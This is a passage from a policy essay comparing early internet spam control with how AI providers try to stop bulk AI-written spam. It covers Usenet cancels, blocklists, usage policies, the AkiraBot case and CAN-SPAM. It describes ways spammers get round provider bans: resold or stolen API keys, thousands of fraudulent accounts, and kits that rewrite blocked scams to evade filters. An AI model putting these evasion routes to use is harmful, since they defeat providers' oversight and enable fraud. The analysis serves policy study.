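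The flood of mail was an indiscriminate punishment that also cut off service to Internet Direct's other customers. The company published the lawyers' telephone number and street address and encouraged angry people to contact them directly. Some of the mail came from people who wanted the lawyers' help.

Techdirt reports that Internet Direct closed the account after three days. But Andrew Mossberg, a network administrator in Miami, complained on 12 April and the next morning replied to news that the company had already disabled it. The company had ample grounds under its user agreement, which prohibited advertising without written consent, required approval for mass mailings, and bound customers to the acceptable-use policy of any network they connected to. Mossberg thought this last term covered NSF's policy, which the lawyers had broken. He suggested reporting them to the state bar, and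 nobody in the correspondence suggested asking NSF to act.

The lawyers had never returned the agreement that Internet Direct mailed them, so they argued that they had only an "implied contract" with the company. They threatened to sue for $250,000 if it blocked their mail, which Wood feared was several times what Internet Direct was worth. The company kept the accounts closed but saved the incoming mail, and began rewriting its contracts to make users liable for such postings.

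In the book they published later that year, Canter and Siegel argued that the codes of conduct users had worked out had no legal force. They mocked the codes as "perceived behavior codes" that conflicted with the laws of "more substantive lands" such as the United States (quoted in Issues in Science and Technology). They were right that custom is not law, but no one had to serve them. A provider could write the custom into a contract, and any server's owner could decline to carry their posts.

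Closing their accounts did not keep them offline, because they could buy new ones. Mossberg wrote that another provider had terminated them for doing the same thing less than three months before the green card posting. Netcom, a larger provider, cancelled their access soon afterwards. Its president cited Usenet's codes of behaviour and a lack of "sensitivity to the cooperative culture of the Internet community", according to Computer-Mediated Communication Magazine (1994).

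By December the lawyers were customers of PSI, which cut off their Usenet access but left their internet connection running. In *The PSI Response to C&S*, Schoffstall (1994) announced that the company would restore Usenet only if a US court ordered it to. He also called PSI a neutral carrier of information and explained that it had stayed silent because of its own lawyers. Administrators who replied were divided. Some thought PSI should have ended the whole relationship over the broken contract, and one suspected it had acted only because retaliatory attacks on the lawyers were overloading its network. Templeton, who was running an electronic newspaper at the time, defended the delay, arguing that businesses refuse customers only as a last resort.

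Nico Garcia, another participant, proposed making each user wait ten minutes between posts to different newsgroups. At that rate, 5,000 separate posts would have taken nearly 35 days, and an administrator could have stopped them after the first few complaints. The delay would have required no judgement about advertising and would hardly have affected ordinary users, but it would have worked only at providers that chose to install it.

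### Cancelling posts on Usenet

Volunteers found a way to delete Usenet spam without the help of the sender's provider. The author of a Usenet post can withdraw it by sending a cancel, a message that instructs servers to delete the post with a given unique identifier. Servers were supposed to ignore a cancel from anyone else, but they checked only the name in its header, so volunteers forged the original poster's name, usually adding a line that identified themselves.

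The *news.admin.net-abuse FAQ* (Southwick, 1996) describes the customs that kept volunteer cancellation orderly. A canceller confirmed by hand that a message was spam and announced the cancellation in a public newsgroup. Cancellers also marked each cancel with a made-up site name, "cyberspam", so that administrators who disagreed could set their servers to ignore those cancels.

They needed a definition of excess that did not depend on what anyone thought of the message. Seth Breidbart supplied a formula, now called the Breidbart Index. For each copy of a message, take the square root of the number of newsgroups that copy appeared in, then add up the results:

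BI = √n₁ + √n₂ + … + √nₖ

Here k is the number of separate copies and n₁ is the number of newsgroups that the first copy reached. The square root makes cross-posting count for less than separate copies, in line with the smaller burden it puts on servers and readers. Someone who wants to reach 36 newsgroups can do it in several ways:

| Separate copies | Newsgroups per copy | Breidbart Index |
|---|---|---|
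| 1 | 36 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 12 |
| 9 | 4 | 18 |
| 36 | 1 | 36 |

*Current Usenet spam thresholds and guidelines* (Skirvin and Lewis, 1998) gives the threshold for cancellation as an index of 20 or more over 45 days. Only the last of the four methods in the table would qualify. A single post could never qualify, because it would have to appear in 400 newsgroups, more than Usenet's software allowed. The green card posting, with 5,000 copies sent to one newsgroup each, scores about 5,000.

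The number 20 was a compromise. Rahul Dhesi, an early advocate of cancelling, preferred a limit of five copies in ten days. The best-known canceller, who worked under the name Cancelmoose, refused to name any figure because people would post one fewer. Southwick thought that a couple of incidents of exactly 19 posts would lead to a much lower limit. Honest users can follow a published limit because they know what is allowed. On Usenet, the limit also restricted the volunteers, who could not cancel a message just because they disliked it.

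Skirvin and Lewis insisted that cancellation depended on how many times someone posted a message and never on its content, even if the message was for a good cause. But cancellers still had to decide which posts were copies of each other. The guidelines counted posts as "substantively identical" if they differed only by small changes for each newsgroup, or if they advertised the same service. This is a useful precedent for counting AI pitches that differ in wording, but someone has to read the posts and recognise the service they advertise.

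In October 1996 the volunteers identified roughly 275,000 spam posts for cancellation, up from about 100,000 a year earlier. Although they removed a lot of spam, the increase shows that cancellation was not deterring people from posting it.

Someone also used forged cancel messages to remove posts from a newsgroup about Scientology because of their content. Dick Cleek, a professor of geography and computer science, said in Westword's *Hunting Rabbits, Serving Spam* that he had never seen this done on a large scale before. Netcom suspended the accounts behind some of the early cancels, and the canceller switched to false names and better-disguised routes.

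Even well-meant cancelling became hard to supervise. In 1996, Southwick knew of no program that cancelled posts unattended. According to Skirvin's *Cancel Messages* (1999), one such program, Cosmo Roadkill, was cancelling most of Usenet's spam by 1999. It made mistakes, and its operator never answered complaints. Some administrators had stopped honouring cancels altogether. Cancelmoose designed a replacement called NoCeM (pronounced "no see 'em"). Under this system, a volunteer published a signed list of posts to ignore, and each site or reader decided whose lists to follow.

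The volunteers had a stronger sanction, the Usenet Death Penalty, for providers that let customers go on spamming. According to Skirvin, a provider that had tolerated abuse for weeks first received warnings, and then people publicly discussed whether it deserved the penalty. If they agreed that it did, the provider had another week to fix the problem. If it didn't, volunteers cancelled every post from its site, including those of customers who had done nothing wrong. Skirvin thought that the penalty's effect was more political than technical and that the threat alone was enough for most providers.

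In April 1998 Chris Lewis, the co-author of the spam guidelines, and about forty other volunteers stopped cancelling spam, hoping to force providers to do their share of the daily work. The strike failed. The volunteers' unpaid work had shielded providers from most of the consequences of their own negligence, and few providers hurried to take over when it stopped.

### Blocklists

Email has no equivalent of a cancel. Once a server has delivered a message, a volunteer elsewhere cannot delete it, so control has to come before delivery. A blocklist extends Postel's 1975 proposal by letting many mail servers share one list of sources to refuse. Suppose that a machine at the address 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver a message:

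1. The receiving server notes the address. The sender can invent the name on the message, but not easily the address, because the receiving server has to send its replies there.
2. The receiving server reverses the four numbers and adds the name of the blocklist, producing something like 99.2.0.192.blocklist.example.
3. It looks this name up in the internet's public directory of names, just as it would look up a website.
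4. If the blocklist's operator has not listed the address, the directory has no entry for the name and delivery continues. If the operator has listed it, the directory returns a code, usually 127.0.0.2.
5. The receiving server then refuses the message, typically before accepting any of its text, and returns an error that may include a link to the reason. The sending server should pass the error on to the author.

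Checking a blocklist takes a fraction of a second and does not depend on the wording of the message. The blocklist's operator only publishes the entries, and the owner of the receiving server decides whether to use them to refuse mail.

Paul Vixie, an engineer who maintained the most widely used directory software, started the Realtime Blackhole List with Dave Rand in 1997. They first distributed it as instructions to routers, so subscribing networks dropped all traffic from listed addresses, including web traffic. The lookup described above came later and affected only mail. Vixie's organisation, the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), listed spammers' own machines and also providers that hosted spammers or left open relays running, which are mail servers that forward mail from anyone to anyone.

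Blocklisting a provider put pressure on it through its other customers. If a provider served one spammer and 5,000 ordinary businesses, the businesses complained when their mail started bouncing, and keeping the spammer then cost the provider more than the spammer paid. The method needed no court or contract, but like the Usenet Death Penalty, it worked by hurting people who had sent no spam.

In 2000, MAPS listed blocks of addresses belonging to Media3, a web-hosting company in Massachusetts, because some of its customers sold tools for spammers. The blocks also included the website of Peacefire, a group that campaigned against internet censorship and had nothing to do with spam. People whose providers used the router version of the list could not visit Peacefire's site. For Peacefire and its readers this was a false positive, but MAPS did not see it as an error because the listing was meant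 to make Media3 drop the offending customers.

Other wrongful refusals came from neglect. ORDB, a list of open relays, closed in December 2006, but many administrators never removed it from their settings. In March 2008 its former operators made it return "listed" for every address so that these administrators would notice, and servers still consulting it began refusing all their mail. A server owner who uses a blocklist depends on its operators, possibly years after forgetting about the list.

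Some companies on the lists sued. Harris Interactive, the polling firm behind the Harris Poll, sued MAPS and several large mail providers in July 2000, complaining that the listing cut it off from millions of people who had signed up for its surveys. It dropped the case within months. Media3 also sued, and in January 2001 a federal court refused to order its removal from the list while the case was pending.

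The longest lawsuit involved Spamhaus, a British blocklist operator. e360 Insight, an Illinois marketing company, sued it in 2006 and won $11.7 million by default after Spamhaus stopped defending the case on the grounds that an American court had no authority over it. An appeals court threw out the award and ordered the damages reassessed. The district court then awarded $27,002, which the appeals court cut to $3 in 2011. The blocklists largely won these cases, but a volunteer project could hardly count on surviving five years of litigation. A sender with a legitimate complaint had no quick remedy either, since it had to persuade the list's operator or pay for a lawsuit.

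Spamhaus also dealt with a problem that Canter and Siegel had exposed: a spammer who lost one account could open another elsewhere. According to a book chapter from O'Reilly, Spamhaus's founder, Steve Linford, coordinated a register of known spammers called Rokso. Providers could check new customers against it before signing a contract. A spammer qualified for the register after three providers had closed its accounts. On Mossberg's account of the earlier termination, Canter and Siegel would have qualified by the summer of 1994.

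### Why disconnection lost its force

In 1978, the Defense Communications Agency needed only a phone call to enforce its ban because a company that lost access to ARPANET had no other network to join. ARPANET's managers also knew who was responsible at each site, and the sites wanted to keep the network usable for their own work. In 1994, Internet Direct could also cut off access to its own machines, and did so within a day, but its customers could move to a competitor.

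Competition also divided the providers' interests, because a bulk sender pays one provider while most of the burden falls on the others. In 1994, PSI had been willing to fight Canter and Siegel in court over Usenet. By about 2000 the company, renamed PSINet, had a "pink contract" with the provider of a spammer called Ronnie Scelson. This was the trade's name for an agreement that allowed a customer to send unsolicited bulk mail. Scelson leased several high-capacity lines and considered himself a legitimate marketer, so providers knew who he was and could have refused him. He was listed in the first version of Rokso, but a listing could not force providers to turn down a spammer's money.

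Blocklists restored some of the lost pressure by making that money more expensive to take. They were much weaker against spammers who sent mail from hijacked home computers, because the owners didn't know what their machines were doing and the spammers could switch to other machines. One seller of such machines, interviewed in ABC News' *Spam Slayer*, checked his stock against the blocklists and threw out the addresses already on them. Listing evidently made a machine unsaleable, but by then it didn't punish anyone who had chosen to send spam.

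Blocklists are also weak against many small senders using AI sales tools. If these senders use ordinary accounts at a few large mail companies, their messages come from the same server addresses as mail from millions of other customers, and a receiving server's owner cannot block those addresses without losing mail that people want. Other networks could threaten to cut off a small provider like Internet Direct, but nobody can credibly threaten the largest mail companies that way, so outside pressure is unlikely to make them close the senders' accounts.

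## Enforcing a ban through AI providers

A company that runs its own AI model can count how much text each customer generates with it, which no single recipient of spam can do. OpenAI keeps its main models on its own servers. People use them through ChatGPT or through other companies' software, which connects to them through a programming interface (API). Every request comes from an account, which OpenAI can close. Its usage policy is therefore today's nearest counterpart to a network's acceptable-use policy.

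### What the rules prohibit

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit spam, but their AI rules don't define it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, lists it with "deceit, fraud, scams" and impersonation. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to "promote or facilitate the generation or distribution of spam". Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) groups it with phishing and malware as a threat to security. Google does define spam in a separate acceptable-use policy for companies that rent its computers. In October 2025 that policy banned "unsolicited mass email, promotions, advertisements, or other solicitations", which combines volume with lack of consent. Because the AI rules have no such definition, the hospice with 20,000 past donors can't tell whether a chatbot may draft its winter appeal.

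Anthropic explicitly bans fake reviews. OpenAI does too, in its rules for ChatGPT agent, which operates websites on the user's behalf. Google's AI policy does not mention reviews, but its ban on deceptive actions would presumably cover fake ones.

The companies differ more over mass messages about politics. OpenAI prohibits lobbying and political campaigning. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* lists "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure as a form of campaigning. Anthropic prohibits automated messages to voters or officials "at scale that conceal their artificial origin". A campaign group's button that files AI-written objections to a building plan might therefore break OpenAI's lobbying rule, but Anthropic's rule would allow it if the letters disclosed that AI wrote them.

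Anthropic has recently shifted the focus of its rules from machine authorship towards deception. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms that used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company gathered its rules on such campaigns into one section, which covers commercial as well as political deception. In the same update, it removed automated publishing from its list of high-risk uses, as Southern (2026) reports in *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*. Uses on the current list require review by a qualified person and a notice that AI was involved. A website can now publish thousands of generated articles without either, provided it is honest about who is behind them.

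Licences for downloadable, open-weight models vary more. Meta's licence for its Llama models includes an acceptable-use policy that bans spam and fake reviews. But the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, and Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0. Both are standard software licences that don't restrict how people use the software. Meta can sue a user who breaks its ban, but the ban is hard to enforce because the company cannot see what people do with copies on their own computers.

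### How a provider notices bulk misuse

Until October 2022, developers needed OpenAI's approval before launching an application. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that it did not permit products that generated tweets or Instagram posts. Developers still had to register their applications until 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT came out. Since then OpenAI has used both software and staff to monitor use. Wolff made a similar change at NSF in about 1990, when he stopped approving American networks one by one, but NSF seems to have replaced those approvals with little monitoring.

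Providers now learn of misuse from account records, automatic scanning and outsiders. Account records include how much a customer requests, at what hours, from where and with whose payment card. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a small group of accounts that drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. OpenAI concluded that the users were probably in mainland China because they wrote their requests in simplified Chinese characters, which are typical of the mainland, and worked mainland office hours.

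Scanning relies on classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a piece of text is to break a rule. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans of requests to its Gemini models, followed by manual review of projects that keep looking suspicious. It gives hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content as examples of what the scans look for. A pitch for a catering company contains none of these, and its text doesn't show that 5,000 other people are getting one. A classifier that reads each message separately will therefore miss most spam unless the provider also counts messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

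Sometimes a provider can find that context in a customer's other requests. OpenAI found people in Cambodia using ChatGPT for the office work of a romance scam, including daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to extract at the end. One user who asked for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". The provider has much less context when a sender uses the model only to write messages.

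Once Anthropic suspects a customer, it may warn them, slow or limit the account, suspend it or close it. Slowing an account resembles the ten-minute delay that Nico Garcia proposed for Usenet, and a provider could apply it to new accounts without judging anyone's purpose. But the provider would have to lift the limit for large legitimate customers, and would then need to know what they are doing.

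### AkiraBot

Outsiders found the best-documented case of bulk AI spam. *AkiraBot*, a 2025 report by the security company SentinelOne, describes a program that filled in contact forms and chat boxes on small businesses' websites to advertise search engine optimisation, a service that promises to move a website up Google's results. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web with SEO Spam* calls the service a scam and puts its price at about $30 a month.

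For each target, the program:

1. copied text from the business's website
2. sent it to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with a template and an instruction to act as "a helpful assistant that generates marketing messages"
3. received a message that mentioned what the business did
4. submitted the message through the site's form, after getting past any test meant to keep programs out

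The messages were all different, so a filter couldn't recognise them by their wording. SentinelOne therefore considers the web addresses they advertised the easiest thing to block. The operator kept changing these addresses, and SentinelOne lists 34 of them.

SentinelOne's numbers are more reliable than most because they come from the program's own logs. Logs from January 2025 show that more than 80,000 websites accepted a message and about 11,000 did not, a success rate of 88%. All the logs together list more than 420,000 targeted websites. They don't show how many owners read the messages or paid for the service. SentinelOne also found five-star reviews of the service on Trustpilot that were very similar to one another, and suspected that the operator had generated some of them.

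OpenAI's fee was probably a minor expense. GPT-4o mini then cost 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens, and a token is about three-quarters of a word. If each request contained 750 words and each reply 110, messages for all 420,000 websites would have cost about $100. Four months of fees from one customer would have covered that, but the operator also paid for services that disguised the program's traffic and solved the tests.

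The files date back to September 2024, so the program ran for at least four months before OpenAI acted. Every version used one of two API keys, the codes that identify a customer's account, so the program was not well hidden from OpenAI. OpenAI thanked SentinelOne for its research, confirmed that spam broke its rules, and said it had disabled "the API key involved" and was still investigating. It did not say whether its own monitoring had detected anything. The volume was tiny by email standards, and each request looked like ordinary marketing work.

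The operator had been spamming before using a language model. SentinelOne found a spam comment from 2023 that matched one of the program's fixed templates. After losing access to OpenAI, the operator could have returned to those templates or switched to another model.

### What the providers' reports record

OpenAI and Anthropic publish periodic reports on misuse they have found. The bulk-text operations in them are mostly scams or influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion through fake accounts. Anthropic's March 2025 report describes an early case, a business that ran influence operations for paying clients. According to AiNews' *Anthropic Details Misuse of Claude AI in Influence and Fraud Campaigns*, the operators used Claude to write posts and to make tactical decisions for more than 100 automated accounts.

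In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that generated batches of short comments and were linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. Accounts on X and Telegram that seemed to belong to people in different parts of the world then posted the comments. Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI judged that the difference was mainly due to how popular the posting accounts already were.

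The Cambodian romance scam, which targeted Indonesian men, also depended on finding an audience. The scammers bought social media advertisements aimed at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist then handed those who responded over to human staff. OpenAI thought the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at once and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

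The largest operation in the report hardly used OpenAI's models. OpenAI learned of it from one account, whose user was linked to Chinese law enforcement and had ChatGPT edit status reports on a campaign to silence critics of the government. The status reports described at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts across scores of platforms. The staff used locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones.

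These cases are a poor guide to how much bulk text gets through. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its examples as the most notable and novel the company found, not as typical misuse. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, adds that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, so its data probably understate what the most capable attackers do. The firm also cites an 8.6% fall in the use of Claude to improve phishing messages and takes it as a sign that attackers have moved on to more valuable uses. But Anthropic's figures would look the same if attackers had instead moved to another company's model.

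The cases also provide little evidence about honest but unsolicited advertising. AkiraBot's messages come closest to the pitches that Kafasis and Heer complained of, but they were selling a scam. A provider has good reason to pursue fraud first, but its published successes are then no evidence that it can control honest unsolicited advertising, which is a larger and more mundane problem.

### Ways around a provider

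An abuser who runs an open-weight model has no account for a provider to ban. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks. It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because hacking software was widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had already reported in July that open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading commercial ones. Neither source deals with spam, but writing a sales email takes a much less capable model than a break-in does. AkiraBot needed only one of the weakest models that OpenAI sold in 2024, so open-weight models have been good enough for spam for some time.

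The illegal resellers that the NCSC mentions sell access to commercial models by sharing accounts without the provider's permission. The provider still receives the requests but doesn't know who is making them. Stolen access hides the user in a similar way. Anthropic describes attackers who broke into a company, took an AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests arrived under the name of a legitimate customer, who was presumably also paying for them. Anthropic prohibits unauthorised resale, and since November OpenAI has required prior approval for services that give others direct access to its models.

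Spreading work over many accounts defeats a limit on each one. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material for its own models. Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Each account averaged about 470 requests a day, which a busy company's software could easily make. Someone could organise bulk writing in the same way. If every exchange on the busiest day had produced one spam email, the total would still have been about one fifty-thousandth of the 160 billion that spammers send daily.

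Some criminals now sell software that uses several companies' models at once. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes TheMailer, a $6,000 kit that buyers run on their own servers. It tests scam emails against spam filters, rewrites the ones that fail and removes patterns typical of machine writing. Each of the six companies sees only part of the work, and if one closes an account, the buyer can still use the other five. The price suggests that the seller expects buyers to earn well from the kit, but it doesn't show how many people have bought it.

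### The comparison with NSFNET

| | NSFNET backbone | Model on a provider's servers | Open-weight model on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce the rules | One agency | Several competing companies | In practice, nobody |
| What the enforcer sees | Addresses, but not purposes | Requests and answers, but usually not recipients | Nothing |
| Other routes for someone excluded | Few until 1991, then commercial networks | Rival companies, resellers and open-weight models | Not applicable |
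| Whether the enforcer also delivers the message | Yes | Usually not | No |

AI companies can see much more of what their users are doing than NSF could. NSF's routing restrictions used only addresses, whereas an AI company can read the message and the instructions that produced it, if its privacy rules allow.

The last row of the table matters more. A network that NSF kept off the backbone lost its connection to the universities that depended on the backbone, and so lost that audience. Someone whom OpenAI bans loses a writing tool but keeps their email account, their list of addresses and whatever the model has already written. They could save 100,000 messages before the ban and send them months later.

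An AI company also can't apply a rule about consent, because it doesn't deliver the messages. It would need to know how many strangers a customer wrote to in a week, but its records usually show only how many messages the customer requested. When the model works as an agent and operates the customer's mail program, the company can count recipients, but it still has to rely on the customer to say who consented. Google runs Gmail as well as Gemini, so it can also refuse a message at the mailbox, even if another company's model wrote it.

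The best way to control small senders may be through the company that makes their sales tool. If the 5,000 people who each send 40 pitches a day all use one tool, and its maker buys the text from a single AI provider, that provider has one customer requesting 200,000 pitches a day, which is easy to notice. The provider could require the toolmaker to cap what each user sends to strangers and what the tool sends in total, just as NSF left the connecting networks to write policies for their own users. OpenAI's new approval requirement doesn't do this, because it exempts applications that only use OpenAI's models to power their features.

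The provider might not want to impose such a cap, since it earns money from every pitch and would lose the customer to a rival. PSINet had the same reason to sign a pink contract with a spammer. None of the cases above shows an AI company knowingly making such a deal, but the incentive grows with the customer's spending. A toolmaker with 5,000 users is worth more to a provider than AkiraBot's operator, who probably spent about $100.

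### The case for enforcing the rules anyway

Bans have the most effect on those with something to lose, such as the publishers and database companies that stayed off NSF's backbone. A toolmaker with investors and a contract has similar reasons to follow its AI supplier's rules, and unlike AkiraBot's operator, it can't easily start again under another name. If much of the AI text that annoys people comes from such tools, clear rules could reduce it even if they had no effect on organised criminals.

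Enforcement also makes abuse harder, though nobody has measured by how much. A spammer who loses a commercial account has to open others, buy resold access or set up an open-weight model, all of which take time or money. AkiraBot's operator evidently preferred to avoid this trouble, since they used OpenAI's model for months when free alternatives existed. This suggests that a ban would have been a nuisance, but it would hardly have been a serious obstacle for someone who had already worked so hard to get past websites' defences.

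The evidence that providers collect may be more useful than closing the accounts. OpenAI could describe the Cambodian scam's departments, methods and accounting because the staff had typed them into ChatGPT. A mail server's operator would have seen only the messages. Anthropic passes what it learns to authorities and other companies, which can act against bank accounts, domain names and social media profiles that an AI company doesn't control. Providers could also keep a shared register of banned customers, as Spamhaus did with Rokso. If they used Rokso's threshold and listed a customer only after three providers had banned it, an honest business wouldn't lose access everywhere because of one company's mistake.

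One model's refusal may do very little to stop a determined group. ChatGPT refused when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

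## Passing a law

### Spam as trespass

American providers took spammers to court before any state had passed a law against spam. They relied on trespass to chattels, an old claim against people who interfere with someone else's movable property. In the leading case, the online service CompuServe sued Cyber Promotions, whose president, Sanford Wallace, sent advertisements to hundreds of thousands of people at once. CompuServe had told Wallace in October 1995 to stop using its equipment. Cyber Promotions sent more mail and, when CompuServe tried to block it, falsified the headers to get past the filters.

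In *CompuServe Incorporated vs. Cyber Promotions, Inc* (Graham, 1997), a federal judge in Ohio ordered Cyber Promotions to stop mailing CompuServe's subscribers while the lawsuit went on. Cyber Promotions had argued that nobody had taken or damaged a computer. The judge replied that the machines were valuable to CompuServe only because they served subscribers, who lost whatever disk space and processing time the bulk mail used up. CompuServe had also lost goodwill. Its customers paid for the time they spent reading and deleting junk mail, and they made 9,970 complaints about it in November 1996, up from about 200 a year earlier.

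Cyber Promotions also argued that CompuServe had invited mail by connecting to the internet. Graham agreed, but held that an owner can withdraw an invitation, as a shopkeeper can tell a customer to leave. The ruling gave a provider's acceptable-use policy some force against senders who had never signed it. Posting the policy online might not have been enough, because senders might never see it, but CompuServe had warned Wallace directly.

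Six years later, California's highest court limited the theory. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six mass emails criticising the company's employment practices, each to as many as 35,000 staff addresses. He stopped writing to anyone who asked him to. The court ruled for Hamidi by four votes to three, according to Holland & Knight's *Intel Corporation v. Hamidi* (2003). In the Supreme Court of California's *Intel Corporation v. Hamidi* (2003), the majority reasoned that the messages had neither damaged Intel's computers nor slowed them down. It held that the time employees lost reading them was not an injury to the computers, just as an unpleasant letter does not injure a mailbox. Providers could still sue spammers who had overburdened their machines.

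Trespass law is therefore little use against bulk AI text. A large mail company would hardly notice the load from 200,000 pitches a day, and AkiraBot spread its messages over about 80,000 websites. Such messages mostly take up readers' time, which is the harm the California court excluded. A provider might also have to find and warn each sender before suing, which CompuServe could do with one firm but nobody could do with 5,000 people who each have a sales tool.

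### State laws and the CAN-SPAM Act

By the time Congress acted in December 2003, 36 states had passed anti-spam laws, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Twenty-two required advertisers to put a label such as "ADV" at the start of the subject line so that recipients could filter the messages, and 26 let recipients sue. California and Delaware required consent before the first message. California's opt-in law, which let recipients claim $1,000 per message, was due to take effect on 1 January 2004. The federal law took effect the same day and overrode it, so it was never tested.

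The federal law is the Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Act, or CAN-SPAM. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces most of it. Its main terms are as follows:

- The Act covers email whose main purpose is to advertise or promote a product or service. Most of its requirements apply to a single message as much as to a million.
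- Senders may not falsify the header, which shows where a message came from, or use a deceptive subject line.
- Each message must offer a working way to opt out. The sender then has ten business days to stop.
- Each unsolicited message must include the sender's postal address and make clear that it is an advertisement, though the Act prescribes no particular label.
- Senders who break these rules face higher penalties if they collected addresses from websites by machine or guessed them. Sending bulk mail through hijacked computers is a crime.
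- The FTC, other federal agencies, state authorities and internet providers can sue. Ordinary recipients cannot.
- The Act overrides state laws that expressly regulate commercial email, except where they prohibit falsehood or deception. Providers remain free to refuse any mail they like.

The legal news service Out-Law put the maximum penalties at $6 million and five years in prison.

DEC could legally send its 1978 message under this Act if it added an opt-out notice and a street address. Many AI pitches break the Act. The ones Heer received had no unsubscribe link, so any that came under American law were probably illegal unless they explained another way to opt out and gave a postal address. But the senders could comply by adding two lines of text, and recipients would still get just as many pitches.

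Congress also asked the FTC to plan a national do-not-email list, modelled on the one for telephone sales. In 2004, the FTC advised against creating the list because spammers could have used it as a directory of working addresses.

### What the Act changed

Large, identifiable companies mostly obeyed the CAN-SPAM Act. Lydia Parnes, an FTC official quoted in Chief Marketer's *FTC*, said that 66% of opt-out links in commercial email had not worked before the Act, and that 89% of the online retailers in a later study honoured opt-out requests. The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because the later study covered 100 top online merchants, who may have behaved better than the average advertiser all along. Still, the FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) concluded that most legitimate marketers were following the rules.

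Most spam did not comply with the Act. MX Logic, which sold spam filtering, calculated that 97% of spam broke the Act in 2004. According to InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'*, the firm never found more than 7% in compliance, and the share later fell below 1%. MX Logic had an interest in such results, but independent work also found low compliance. *CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2009) describes a study by Grimes, who checked samples of 1,100 unsolicited messages and found that 14.3% complied six months after the Act took effect and 5.7% two years after.

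Kigerl's study used 2.07 million messages sent between 1998 and 2008 to bait addresses, which exist only to attract spam. A program searched each message for signs of compliance, such as the word "unsubscribe" or a street address. Kigerl found no detectable increase in either after the Act, and no detectable change in the volume of spam.

The finding about volume is weaker than it sounds. Kigerl tested for a sudden shift in January 2004, but the monthly counts varied so much that the data are consistent with anything from a 55% fall to a rise of about 70%. The test would also have missed a gradual effect.

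Other evidence on volume is inconsistent. The FTC reported in 2005 that spam was levelling off and that less of it was reaching inboxes than in 2003, mainly because of better filters. MessageLabs, another filtering company, saw spam rise from 60% to 80% of all email during the Act's first year. Both could be true, since the FTC counted messages and MessageLabs measured spam's share of all email. The email expert John Levine wrote in *FTC says CAN SPAM is working. Are they kidding?* (Internet and e-mail policy and practice, 2005) that he had seen no drop at his own mail server.

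The FTC's favourable findings and Kigerl's unfavourable ones mostly concern different senders. Nobody uses a bait address to shop or sign up for newsletters, so it receives little mail from law-abiding shops. The FTC distinguished legitimate marketers from "outlaw" spammers, who hid their identities and might infect a recipient's computer. Although it was defending the law, it thought technology might be the most useful tool against the outlaws.

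Criminals may have responded to enforcement even if they ignored the Act's rules. In *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, Kigerl (2015) compared 5.5 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013 with news reports of legal action in each month. Months with more trials and convictions were followed by months with less spam, while fines made no visible difference. Reports of spammers in detention were associated with more spam, but longer total detention was associated with less. Kigerl suggests that brief detentions embolden spammers by making the punishment look trivial.

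These are correlations, and Kigerl's summary does not rule out other causes, such as takedowns of the servers that controlled hijacked machines. A conviction could also reduce spam by putting one large sender in prison, even if it deterred no one else.

Enforcers have brought too few cases to test deterrence properly. In the Act's first two years, the FTC brought about 20 cases, and the Justice Department, states and providers together brought just over 30 more. The FTC said it had to find the spammer, prove that person's legal responsibility, and then obtain money. Jim Cashel, a lawyer quoted in *The Web* (2005), wanted Congress to let citizens sue if the FTC would not do more. In Cloudmark's *Ten Years of CAN-SPAM*, an employee of the filtering company complained that he could not sue even a travel website that refused to let him unsubscribe.

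Regulators can collect penalties from a company with an office and a bank account. In 2024 Verkada, which makes security cameras, agreed to pay $2.95 million over its marketing emails, at the time the FTC's largest penalty under the Act. Facebook won far larger judgments against the spammers Adam Guerbuez ($873 million in 2008) and Sanford Wallace ($711 million in 2009), but neither man could pay anything close to that. CompuServe had sued Wallace in 1996, but he did not go to prison until 2016, when a judge sentenced him to 30 months for spamming Facebook's users.

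### Opt-in laws abroad

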